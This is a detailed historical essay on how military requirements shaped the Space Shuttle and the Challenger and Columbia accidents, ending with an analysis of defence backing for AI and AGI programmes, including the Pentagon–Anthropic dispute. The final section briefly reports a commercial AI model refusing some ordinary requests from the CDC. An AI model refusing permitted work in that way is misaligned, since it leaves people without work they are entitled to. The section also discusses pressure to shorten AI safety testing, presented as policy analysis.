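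NASA's Administrator, James Beggs, was furious and saw the plan as "only a ploy of the Air Force to abandon the Shuttle". He argued that if the military left, each remaining flight would cost more and commercial customers would leave too. This argument was sound, because most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed. NASA's argument about safety was weaker. Its officials pointed out that the Shuttle, unlike expendable rockets, had never failed, but by March 1984 it had flown only ten times. Even if each launch had a one in 15 chance of failing, ten successes in a row would happen about half the time.

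NASA then tried to supply the rocket itself. It first encouraged Congress to demand a much larger launcher, which NASA would build from Shuttle parts. When that failed, it entered two designs in the Air Force's competition. According to Aldridge, Air Force engineers found that one design, which had two Shuttle boosters around a central stage, would be uncontrollable as it climbed. The other was far bigger than any planned satellite needed. He also writes that NASA officials warned companies that bidding against the agency would harm their business with it.

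Aldridge, who won the dispute, makes these charges and offers private conversations as evidence. Hays warns that the essay favours the Air Force, though he found no other account as detailed. But the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, supported Aldridge's central point in September 1984, when it agreed that the military needed a second launcher. An enlarged Titan won the competition.

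Beggs and Aldridge settled their dispute on 14 February 1985, at a meeting hosted by the National Security Council. NASA accepted the Air Force's plan for ten new rockets, two a year from 1988 to 1992. In return, the Pentagon promised to buy at least a third of the Shuttle's flights for ten years. At the 24 flights a year that NASA still expected, that would have meant at least 80 military missions. Reagan approved the deal eleven days later.

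### Grounded satellites

The new rocket, later named the Titan IV, came too late for the emergency it was meant to cover. In August 1985 an older Titan failed after launch from Vandenberg and destroyed a secret satellite. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, and in April another Titan exploded. These failures left the United States for a time with no dependable way to launch a heavy satellite. SpaceNews puts the interruption to national security launches at 30 months.

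Aldridge traced both Titan failures to the decision to close the production line. By his account, experienced workers were leaving, quality control had slipped, and someone had left a booster uncovered in the rain. If he is right, the Shuttle-only policy weakened the rockets the country needed when the Shuttle stopped flying. But his explanation suited his argument for keeping Titans in production, and he gives no findings from the accident investigations. Whatever caused the failures, under Cook's 1977 guidance the NRO would have had satellites that fitted rockets still in production. According to The Space Review, nearly half a dozen of its spacecraft could fly only on the Shuttle and had to wait for it.

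The Shuttle that returned in 1988 was also less useful to the military. After the accident NASA cancelled the lighter boosters and other measures that would have raised its payload. David reports that this left it 16,000 pounds short of its target from Vandenberg. The target was 32,000 pounds, so the Shuttle could have carried only half of what NASA had promised, and less than the military's old Titans. For safety reasons, NASA also gave up on carrying the hydrogen-fuelled Centaur stage in the bay. Without it the Shuttle could not send several military satellites weighing over 5,000 pounds to geosynchronous orbit. The Air Force had asked for a 15-foot bay largely for missions of that kind.

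In December 1986 Reagan ordered agencies to use a mixture of the Shuttle and expendable rockets. His directive replaced the agreement of February 1985, under which the Pentagon had promised to buy a third of all Shuttle flights. The Air Force raised its order from 10 Titan IVs to 41 and bought smaller rockets as well. The first Titan IV flew in June 1989. It had a bulging nose because the satellites it carried had grown wide to suit the Shuttle. The Space Review calls the Titan IV expensive and finicky, and only a modest improvement.

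### How many secret flights?

Published counts of the military's secret Shuttle missions range from about six to ten, mainly because writers count different things. David lists ten dedicated, classified missions, two before *Challenger* and eight between 1988 and 1992. *Back in black* also gives ten, but says all of them carried intelligence payloads. More recent articles in The Space Review count only NRO missions, and give "approximately a half dozen" in 2022 and seven in 2026.

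The figures agree if NASA devoted ten flights to the military and seven of them carried NRO payloads. Of the other three, one released a pair of military communications satellites in October 1985, and another released a missile-warning satellite in November 1991. The third was probably STS-39, an April 1991 flight devoted largely to missile-defence experiments. On this reading, *Back in black* counted three missions too many as intelligence flights, and David called some flights classified although the military had openly announced their main cargo. None of these counts includes the fourth Shuttle flight, in the summer of 1982, which carried a secret military payload but was not a dedicated military mission.

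By any count, the military flew far fewer Shuttle missions than the 260 or so that the Pentagon had first planned. It stopped putting satellites on the Shuttle after the tenth mission, in 1992. Those ten made up 7 per cent of all Shuttle flights, compared with the 35 per cent once forecast.

### Who bore the loss

The military did not escape cheaply. The table lists the main sums, in the dollars of the time.

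| Item | Amount | Whose budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving NRO satellites to the Shuttle, 1975–82, including backup rockets (projected) | $467.1 million | NRO |
| Extra money for Shuttle development, 1980 | $1 billion | Air Force |
| Military Shuttle facilities and programmes given up after *Challenger* | At least $5 billion | Mostly Air Force |
| New and expanded rocket programmes after *Challenger* | $12 billion | Air Force |
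| *Endeavour*, the orbiter that replaced *Challenger* | $2.1 billion | NASA |

The $5 billion is a *New York Times* reporter's estimate, which Hays cites. SLC-6 accounts for $3.3 billion of it. The rest includes the control centre in Colorado, which the Air Force stopped developing for the Shuttle in 1987, and the Manned Spaceflight Engineers, a group the Air Force disbanded. Only part of the $12 billion was a loss, since the military would have had to pay for launches of some kind anyway. The NRO also lost time, and it paid to fit its satellites to the Shuttle and then to build a rocket that could carry the modified satellites.

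Other users also suffered, though they had been given no say. NASA's scientists had been ordered to launch everything on the Shuttle, and the backlog delayed the Galileo probe to Jupiter and the Hubble telescope by years. NASA had 44 commitments to commercial and foreign customers when *Challenger* was lost, and Reagan's new rules allowed it to keep only 20. Hays observes that many groups had been unhappy with the Shuttle before the accident, but only the NRO had the influence to get its own new rocket.

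NASA's loss is harder to put in dollars. It lost the reason it had accepted a larger and heavier orbiter, and the customer whose satellites had twice helped to save the programme in Washington. The military's departure probably did not cause the low flight rate, because NASA already had a queue of payloads and never managed more than nine flights in a year. Twelve military missions a year would have used the entire fleet.

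NASA had little ground for complaint. The military had agreed to move its satellites once the Shuttle proved reliable and economical, and it proved to be neither. NASA had obtained that commitment with a forecast that its own deputy administrator later disowned. When the bargain failed, the Air Force could close its facilities and order more Titans, with Congress paying for both, but NASA could not rebuild its orbiters, which made more than 80 further flights after the last military mission in December 1992.

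## Which accident risks came from the military requirements

Two accidents in 135 Shuttle flights killed fourteen astronauts, and a common explanation is that the military's requirements made the vehicle dangerous. The best official support for this is in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), where the Board wrote that a Shuttle "designed to be all things to all people" carried greater risks than one with more realistic goals would have. The other main source is the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission.

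A military requirement could have contributed to an accident by four routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | Who supports it | How well it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The long glide required a larger wing with more heat protection | The Columbia Board, as a source of complexity | Weak for *Columbia*, irrelevant to *Challenger* |
| A heavier vehicle strained the engines | McLucas, who did not mention accidents | A real risk, but it caused neither accident |
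| A big vehicle on a small budget ended up with solid boosters and an orbiter beside the tank | The Board blames the budget; the link to size is an inference | Moderate for *Challenger*, weak for *Columbia* |
| Carrying every national payload created pressure to fly often | The Rogers Commission, which blames the schedule but not the military | Moderate for *Challenger*, absent for *Columbia* |

### Challenger: from the joint to the launch

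Each solid booster contained four stacked steel cases of fuel. At each joint between cases, a lip on the upper case (the tang) fitted into a slot on the lower one (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap against hot gas. One of these joints, near the bottom of the right-hand booster, failed on 28 January 1986.

The booster's design came mainly from the Air Force's Titan III solid rocket, which was one of the most reliable ever made. Thiokol, the Utah company that won the Shuttle contract, changed the joint, and the Rogers Commission described the changes in detail.

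| | Titan III joint | Shuttle joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First barrier to hot gas | Insulation on the two cases, fitted tightly together | Putty |
| O-rings | One, moulded in a single piece | Two, each glued together from sections |
| Tang | Shorter | Longer, to make room for the second ring, and easier to bend |
| Use of the case | One flight | Up to 20 flights |

None of these changes came from a military requirement. The second ring was a backup, and it let technicians check the seal cheaply by pumping gas between the two rings. Reusing the cases was supposed to save money. Thiokol also loosened the fit slightly because it had to assemble its test motors horizontally, whereas crews had always stacked Titans upright. NASA chose Thiokol in November 1973 because it made the lowest bid, although the evaluators had ranked it last of four on design and development.

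In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but its two interlocking parts, the tang and clevis, bent apart by up to 0.052 inches at the first O-ring. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more warnings, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. Thiokol thought the joint was adequate, and NASA kept it. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. In December 1982, Marshall's managers formally accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, but the flights continued.

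On the morning of *Challenger*'s last launch, the air temperature was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The Rogers Commission estimated that the booster joint was at about 28 degrees. When the booster lit, gas pressure widened the joint's gap at the first O-ring by as much as 0.029 inches within 0.6 seconds. The ring had to spring back into shape fast enough to fill the gap, but in tests, rubber at 30 degrees responded only a fifth as fast as rubber at 75.

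Two other things probably made the problem worse. Earlier flights had stretched the cases, leaving a fit so tight that the ring filled its groove and gas could not get behind it to push it into place. The putty may also have held back the gas for half a second or more, until the gap was wide. Smoke came from the joint within 0.7 seconds. Flame appeared at about 58 seconds, burned into the external tank and weakened the booster's lower attachment. The vehicle broke up at 73 seconds.

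The Shuttle's layout made the booster joint open wider. The main engines were on the orbiter, at one side of the stack, and started 6.6 seconds before the boosters. Their thrust bent the boosters forward. When the hold-down bolts released, the boosters sprang back and vibrated, which widened the gap in the joint by about 10 per cent. A strut tying the booster to the tank, close to the point that failed, added another 10 to 21 per cent.

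Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall the night before the launch that cold could stiffen the O-rings and cause a disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall centre, company executives and Marshall project managers rejected their calls for a delay. Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its management reversed that advice over the engineers' objections. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice or the recent trouble with the joint. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

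| Link in the chain | Traceable to a military requirement? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid boosters instead of liquid ones | Partly | The full-size vehicle and the spending limit together ruled out liquid boosters |
| A joint that opened under pressure | No | Thiokol altered the Titan design for reuse, testing and cost |
| Keeping the joint after 1977 | No | NASA and Thiokol judged the problem acceptable |
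| Boosters and orbiter attached to the sides of a tank | Partly, but weakly | NASA adopted this layout to save money |
| Pressure to fly often | Partly | NASA had promised to carry every payload, including the military's |
| Launching in the cold | No | Managers overruled engineers and did not tell their superiors |

The choice of solid boosters is the strongest link between the accident risks and the military requirements. It explains why *Challenger* had boosters with joints, but not why the joints were badly designed. NASA could have bought the same boosters from the same company even if it had no military customers, and it could have insisted on the redesign that Ray asked for in 1977 even if it had many.

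The main engines did not contribute to the Challenger accident. Divers recovered all three, and the Rogers Commission found that they had run normally until their hydrogen supply failed. McLucas may still have been right that a smaller Shuttle would have strained its engines less, and engine trouble was a serious danger. If two engines had failed in the first five or six minutes, the crew would have had to ditch in the sea, which NASA did not expect them to survive. Weight was also a concern at landing. The Rogers Commission listed four missions whose planned landing weights were over the limit, and the brakes and tyres had worried NASA for years. An orbiter burst a tyre at Kennedy Space Center in April 1985. A lighter orbiter would have reduced these risks, although they did not cause either the Challenger or the Columbia accident.

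### Pressure to fly

NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Nine had already strained its workforce and its supply of spare parts. The Rogers Commission found that some workers at Kennedy had been working 72 hours a week or more, and that technicians had taken 45 parts from other orbiters to get *Challenger* ready. NASA had made the parts shortage worse in October 1985 by cutting $83 million from the $285 million that the orbiter programme had requested for spare parts and related support.

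Flights also came too close together for engineers to learn from each one. The previous mission was still in orbit when NASA held its main readiness review for *Challenger*. Inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters four days after the review and found more O-ring damage.

Part of this pressure goes back to the original bargain. NASA had justified the Shuttle with forecasts that included every military satellite, and in July 1982 President Reagan made it the country's primary launcher for military and civil missions. But only two of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last were dedicated military missions. The Commission's list of the main schedule changes in 1985 includes a faulty NASA communications satellite, requests from commercial customers, and the late addition of a senator and a congressman to crews, but no dedicated military mission. By then NASA was fighting to keep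 the Air Force's satellites on the Shuttle, so its need for customers explains the pressure better than any military demand does.

The military's plans would have worsened the shortage of spare parts later in 1986. *Discovery* was due to go to Vandenberg and the other three orbiters to fly from Florida, which would have left none to take parts from. Horace Lamberth, who directed Shuttle engineering at Kennedy, thought the shortage would have brought the programme to its knees that spring.

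It is less certain that the schedule affected the decision the night before the launch. All the key participants testified under oath that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to launch, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone had. It wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

Because the Shuttle was meant to carry every payload, it had to carry dangerous ones too. NASA planned to launch two space probes in May 1986 with hydrogen-fuelled Centaur stages in the payload bay. If a crew had to turn back during the climb, they would have had to dump the stage's propellants overboard, and safety reviewers were still unsure how to do that. NASA had already waived several safety rules. The Air Force had wanted a wide bay partly for stages like the Centaur. Its own version was to have extra safety features, which NASA had left off its first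 two Centaurs in the rush to launch on time. After *Challenger*, NASA set aside more than $75 million to improve them before it gave up on carrying the Centaur.

### Columbia: from the foam to the wing

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank near one of the struts that held the orbiter's nose. It hit the left wing and broke a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the material that protected the wing's leading edge from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that superheated air entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February. The orbiter broke up over Texas.

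NASA's design rules had assumed that this would not happen. They did not allow the critical part of the tank to shed debris, so the leading-edge panels had to survive only very small impacts, with an energy below 0.006 foot-pounds, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported. In July 2003, researchers at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel at 777 feet per second. It made a hole about 16 inches across. The energy of the block was

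½ × (1.67 ÷ 32.2) × 777² ≈ 15,700 foot-pounds

The block struck the panel at a shallow angle of about 25 degrees, so much of its motion was along the surface. The motion directly into the panel accounted for about 2,800 foot-pounds of energy, still some 470,000 times the design limit.

| Link in the chain | Traceable to a military requirement? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foam breaking off the tank | No | A tank of liquid hydrogen needs insulation whatever the orbiter carries |
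| An orbiter mounted beside the tank | Partly, but weakly | NASA moved the propellant outside mainly to save money |
| Foam hitting the wing | Partly, but weakly | The delta wing was a larger target |
| The panel breaking | No | NASA had assumed that no large debris would hit it |
| Hot gas destroying the wing | No | Any winged orbiter has to lose the same orbital speed |
| Managers' response during the flight | No | The military had stopped sending satellites up on the Shuttle ten years earlier |

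The Air Force's early preference for an aluminium airframe probably made no difference. NASA had its own financial reasons for choosing aluminium. Titanium tolerates more heat, but it could not have withstood the temperatures the tiles were exposed to.

*Columbia*'s managers were under schedule pressure too, but theirs came from what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called an artificial deadline for delivering Node 2, a module of the International Space Station. The Board blamed this deadline and criticised how managers had handled concerns about the wing during the flight. It gave such organisational causes as much weight as the foam.

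### "All things to all people"

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best-known judgement covers much more than the Air Force's requirements. The history chapter in the first volume of its report lists the conflicting aims that shaped the Shuttle: large payloads, a long cross-range, low development costs and even lower running costs. The cross-range and much of the payload requirement came from the military. The White House limited development costs, and NASA promised the low running costs. The Board thought that NASA's promise of a vehicle that could fly many times a year, almost on demand, was a greater compromise than any part of the design.

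This judgement also has a weaker basis than the Board's account of the foam, which rests on wreckage, flight data and impact tests. For the decisions of 1969 to 1972, the Board relied mainly on Logsdon's 1986 article and on general histories, including Heppenheimer's, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The Board's chapter also did not compare the Shuttle's risks with those of a specific simpler design.

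Neither accident began in a part that only the military had wanted. NASA would have needed boosters and an insulated tank even for a Shuttle that carried only NASA's cargo. It is still reasonable to argue that the military's requirements added risk in general, because they made an already difficult design harder and a vehicle with more new technology has more ways to fail.

### A smaller orbiter with straight wings

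A smaller orbiter with straight wings would still have been exposed to falling foam insulation. It would have needed liquid hydrogen from an insulated tank, and putting that tank outside the orbiter saved money whatever the orbiter's size. NASA mounted the main engines on the orbiter so that it could reuse them, and they had to point downwards at lift-off. This placed the orbiter beside the tank, where falling debris could hit it.

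Foam might have hit straight wings less often but done more damage when it did. A leading edge swept back at 45 degrees is about 40 per cent longer than a straight one that reaches equally far from the body, and a smaller orbiter would have needed less wing overall. But foam moving back along the vehicle hits a swept edge at a slant and can hit a straight one head-on. If the test block had hit the panel squarely, more than five times as much of its energy would have gone into breaking the panel.

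Faget's plan for a short, nose-high re-entry might have given a slightly damaged orbiter a better chance of surviving, but a 16-inch hole would probably have destroyed either his orbiter or the one that was built.

The shape of the wing played no part in the *Challenger* accident, but the size of the Shuttle might have. The 12-by-40-foot version that John Sullivan of the budget office favoured in 1971 was to use the Titan III's solid boosters, whose joints had tightly fitting insulation and bent less under pressure than the Shuttle's. This is the best argument that a smaller Shuttle would have avoided the accident, but it depends on NASA leaving the Titan joint alone. The changes that weakened the joint came partly from the wish to reuse the cases, and NASA would have wanted to reuse a smaller booster's cases too. Titans could also fail, and one exploded in April 1986.

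The record of other rockets also suggests that a smaller Shuttle, flown as often, might well have killed a crew in some other way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that launchers of all designs fail between 2 and 5 per cent of the time. At those rates, 135 flights would bring roughly three to seven failures. The comparison is rough, because a failed satellite launch may only leave its cargo in the wrong orbit.

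Putting the crew on top of the rocket, as Dale Reed proposed with a small glider on a Titan III, would have improved safety more. Foam from the stages below could not have fallen on the glider, and an escape rocket might have pulled it clear of a failing booster. But such a glider could not also have carried a 30,000-pound satellite. NASA put crews and heavy cargo in the same vehicle because it had promised that the Shuttle would replace the country's other rockets, and launching military satellites was a large part of that promise. Combining them was probably the most important way NASA's bargain with the Air Force affected safety, though NASA had proposed the bargain and the Air Force had only set its terms.

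### Why the crews had no way out

In 1971 Rockwell compared three escape systems for NASA. The Rogers Commission reprinted its estimates.

| System | Highest altitude for use (feet) | Weight (pounds) | Development cost (1971 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ejection seats | 60,000 | 1,760 | $10 million |
| Enclosed ejection seats | 100,000 | 5,200 | $7 million |
| Separable crew cabin | 100,000 | 14,000 | $292 million |

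NASA fitted ejection seats for the two pilots on the first four flights. It stopped using them when later missions carried more people, because the flight deck had room for only two ejection seats and only a separable cabin could have protected a full crew.

Separating from the boosters while they were still firing was also dangerous, because the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently. NASA considered a way to cut off the boosters' thrust, but the jolt could have broken up the vehicle. Strengthening the orbiter to withstand it would have added 19,600 pounds, and NASA dropped the idea in April 1973.

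Together with the separable cabin, this would have added 33,600 pounds, which is just over half of the Shuttle's intended payload from Florida and 84 per cent of the 40,000 pounds the Air Force wanted to send into polar orbit. Weight was therefore a serious obstacle, and the military's lifting requirement made it harder for NASA to give up payload for safety.

A Shuttle without that requirement might still have had no escape system. A smaller vehicle would have had even less weight to spare, because the cabin would have taken 22 per cent of a 65,000-pound payload but 47 per cent of the 30,000 pounds that OMB's smaller Shuttle was to carry. The cabin would also have cost nearly 6 per cent of the development budget, which was already at its limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists cost, complexity and limited usefulness alongside weight as NASA's reasons. It also describes an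 early assumption that the Shuttle would be like an airliner, whose passengers have no ejection seats. The military requirements are therefore at most a weak and partial explanation for the lack of an escape system.

An escape system might not have saved either crew. The Board wrote that *Columbia* broke up in a phase of flight in which its design gave the crew no chance of survival. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that any of the systems NASA had studied would have saved *Challenger*'s crew, because the failure came so fast and without warning. That conclusion is slightly uncertain, because *Challenger*'s cabin seems to have stayed largely intact during the break-up. Investigators found no sign of fire or explosion on it, and its damage was consistent with hitting the sea. A separable cabin with its own parachutes might have given the crew some chance, but only if its equipment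 had also survived.

After *Challenger*, NASA gave crews a way to bail out during a steady, low-speed glide, though no crew ever used it. Tests had shown that someone jumping from the hatch could hit the wing, the tail or an engine pod, so the crew would slide down a long pole that carried them clear of the wing.

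## What the case implies for a civilian AGI programme that needs defence backing

A government might one day ask a civilian agency to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If money ran short, the agency might turn to the military for support, as NASA did in 1970. The Shuttle's history suggests how such a bargain can go wrong, but applying it to AI is an inference, and the two technologies differ in important ways.

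### Five conditions

NASA's bargain with the Air Force over the Shuttle turned out badly because five conditions held at the same time. NASA needed the Air Force more than the Air Force needed NASA. The military's requirements entered the design early, before anyone had tested the need for them. The military paid almost nothing towards developing the vehicle. National policy then made the Shuttle the only launcher for most satellites. When the Shuttle fell short of expectations, the military could go back to its rockets.

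Payment matters because it affects how carefully a sponsor chooses its requirements. Suppose that a requirement is worth b to the sponsor and adds c to the programme's cost, and that the sponsor pays a share s of that cost. The sponsor gains by asking for it whenever

b > s × c

The civilian agency gains by agreeing to a requirement whenever its own share of the cost is less than the sponsor's support is worth to it. If the sponsor pays nothing, it will ask for anything that might be useful, and an agency fighting for survival may agree even when the requirement costs far more than it is worth. In December 1971 NASA estimated that the full-size Shuttle would cost $0.5 billion more to develop than the smallest one it would accept. The Air Force never had to decide whether the bigger vehicle was worth $100 million, as it would have if it had been paying a fifth of that difference.

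The other conditions made such mistakes harder to correct, because NASA was left with the orbiters when the military's plans changed.

### The Genesis Mission

The nearest American counterpart to NASA in AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), puts the Energy Department in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, but the order does not mention AGI. McKenzie (2025) reported that officials compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Unlike the Shuttle, neither was a civilian programme that needed military backing. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, and Congress paid for Apollo without expecting it to carry military satellites.

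The mission's finances look more like the Shuttle's. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, says money is limiting its impact. Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the wider effort, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion, largely in computing power and access to AI models. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google.

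Gil therefore has some of the same reasons to look for powerful allies that NASA had in 1970. The order gives the Pentagon no special say over the platform, though any participating agency can propose problems for the mission to work on. The Energy Department looks after America's nuclear weapons, so it was never as purely civilian as NASA. National security is one of the mission's official aims. It is also one of the three fields covered by the nearly 300 projects the department chose in July, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

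The Pentagon also plans to use the platform. Its January 2026 AI strategy promised to support the platform so that troops and weapons developers could benefit from its computing power (Department of War, 2026). The public text attaches no conditions to that support, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

### What the Pentagon wants from AI suppliers

Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, used the same strategy to set terms for AI suppliers. Officials had 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force, not a stricter one. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

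He was willing to accept some risk in return for speed. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. He also wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed that of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI model reliably follow human intentions and values.

The table separates these published demands from what a defence sponsor might ask of a civilian AGI programme. Everything in the last column is hypothetical.

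| Subject | Published demand or plan | Possible demand on a civilian AGI programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | AI models for military staff at every level of classification | Training and testing at classified sites, closed to outside researchers |
| Usage limits | "Any lawful use" in every AI contract | A model trained from the start not to refuse military tasks |
| Cyber and targeting functions | AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to striking targets | These functions in the programme's main model |
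| Delivery dates | New models in service within 30 days of public release | A fixed completion date, which could shorten safety testing |
| Computing | Military use of the Genesis platform | First claim on the computers, like the priority that military missions gained on the Shuttle in 1980 |

Hegseth's 30-day limit starts when a company releases a model to the public. It puts time pressure on the military's own checks, but a developer can still test for as long as it likes before release. A civilian programme would be in a weaker position if it had promised the Pentagon a model by a certain date before knowing its test results.

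### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to an open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

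That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that the platform launched in December with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

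In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that current AI systems were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved, though such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier.

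The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful military operations. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would hold "any veto power" over it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that commanders cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

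The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. But Amodei's example of purchased data shows that they may also have meant different things by "surveillance".

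Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

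Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court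 would probably rehear the case.

### How far the conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Leading AI companies | Genesis Mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs the sponsor more than the sponsor needs it | Mostly no | Partly, because it is short of money |
| Requirements fixed early | Mostly no | Partly, through its security rules |
| Sponsor pays little | Yes | Unclear, because published totals do not show a defence share |
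| Becomes the only supplier | No, except perhaps for particular tasks | No |
| Sponsor can leave | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic did not depend on the Pentagon's money. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, more than the $200 million limit on its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic could therefore refuse terms that NASA, with no other source of income, would have found hard to refuse.

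An AI company that turns down a defence sponsor may lose far more than the sponsor was paying it, because the government could also threaten its income from other customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. By contrast, when NASA asked about a smaller payload bay in 1971, the Air Force warned only that it would keep some of its Titan rockets.

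In a dispute with the Pentagon, a civilian agency would have no outside customers to lose, but it would also have fewer ways to resist. Anthropic won in court in California on its rights to free speech and due process. A federal agency in a similar dispute would have to take it to the White House, where NASA had to argue for the Shuttle.

The Pentagon pays only a small part of the cost of developing the models it uses. Hegseth's strategy relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI. As with the Shuttle, the military can therefore make demands without paying for most of the development. A developer can also add an "any lawful use" clause to a contract at little expense. If the model makes a mistake or someone misuses it, the harm falls on other people and may not appear in either side's budget.

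AI differs most from the Shuttle in that the military does not have to rely on one supplier. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to use Grok, xAI's model, on classified and unclassified military networks. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy also requires military systems to have replaceable parts, so that the department can change suppliers quickly.

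Changing suppliers is much faster with software than with rockets. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, a government lawyer said the Pentagon meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's order. The first Titan IV launched more than five years after the Air Force decided in 1984 to buy a new heavy rocket. The ability to switch quickly gives the sponsor more bargaining power, because its threat to leave is easier to believe, but it also protects the country if one supplier fails.

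A government can still lose a lot by leaving a supplier whose model is far better at an important task. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with advanced cyber abilities. News reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency was using it. Seventeen former security officials later asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they cited the Pentagon's own interest in Mythos as a sign of what the government could lose by excluding the company. Merging the leading laboratories into one national AGI project would create the same dependence on a single supplier across the whole field.

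### Why software is easier to change than a spacecraft

NASA could not build one orbiter for the Air Force and a cheaper one, without the extra heat protection, for itself, but AI developers can copy a model and change the copy. Since March 2025 Anthropic has offered national security users a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem for that agency, so other customers did not need to use a less restricted model.

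An AGI programme could adapt separate copies of its model for military and civilian use, so a sponsor's special needs would not have to affect every user. This may be the biggest difference from the Shuttle. It would matter less if those needs shaped the main model's training before the programme copied it. A programme that taught its main model to find targets or break into computers would have to remove or block those abilities in the civilian version. Foreign governments might also doubt that the versions were separate, much as Soviet analysts saw a military purpose behind NASA's civilian missions.

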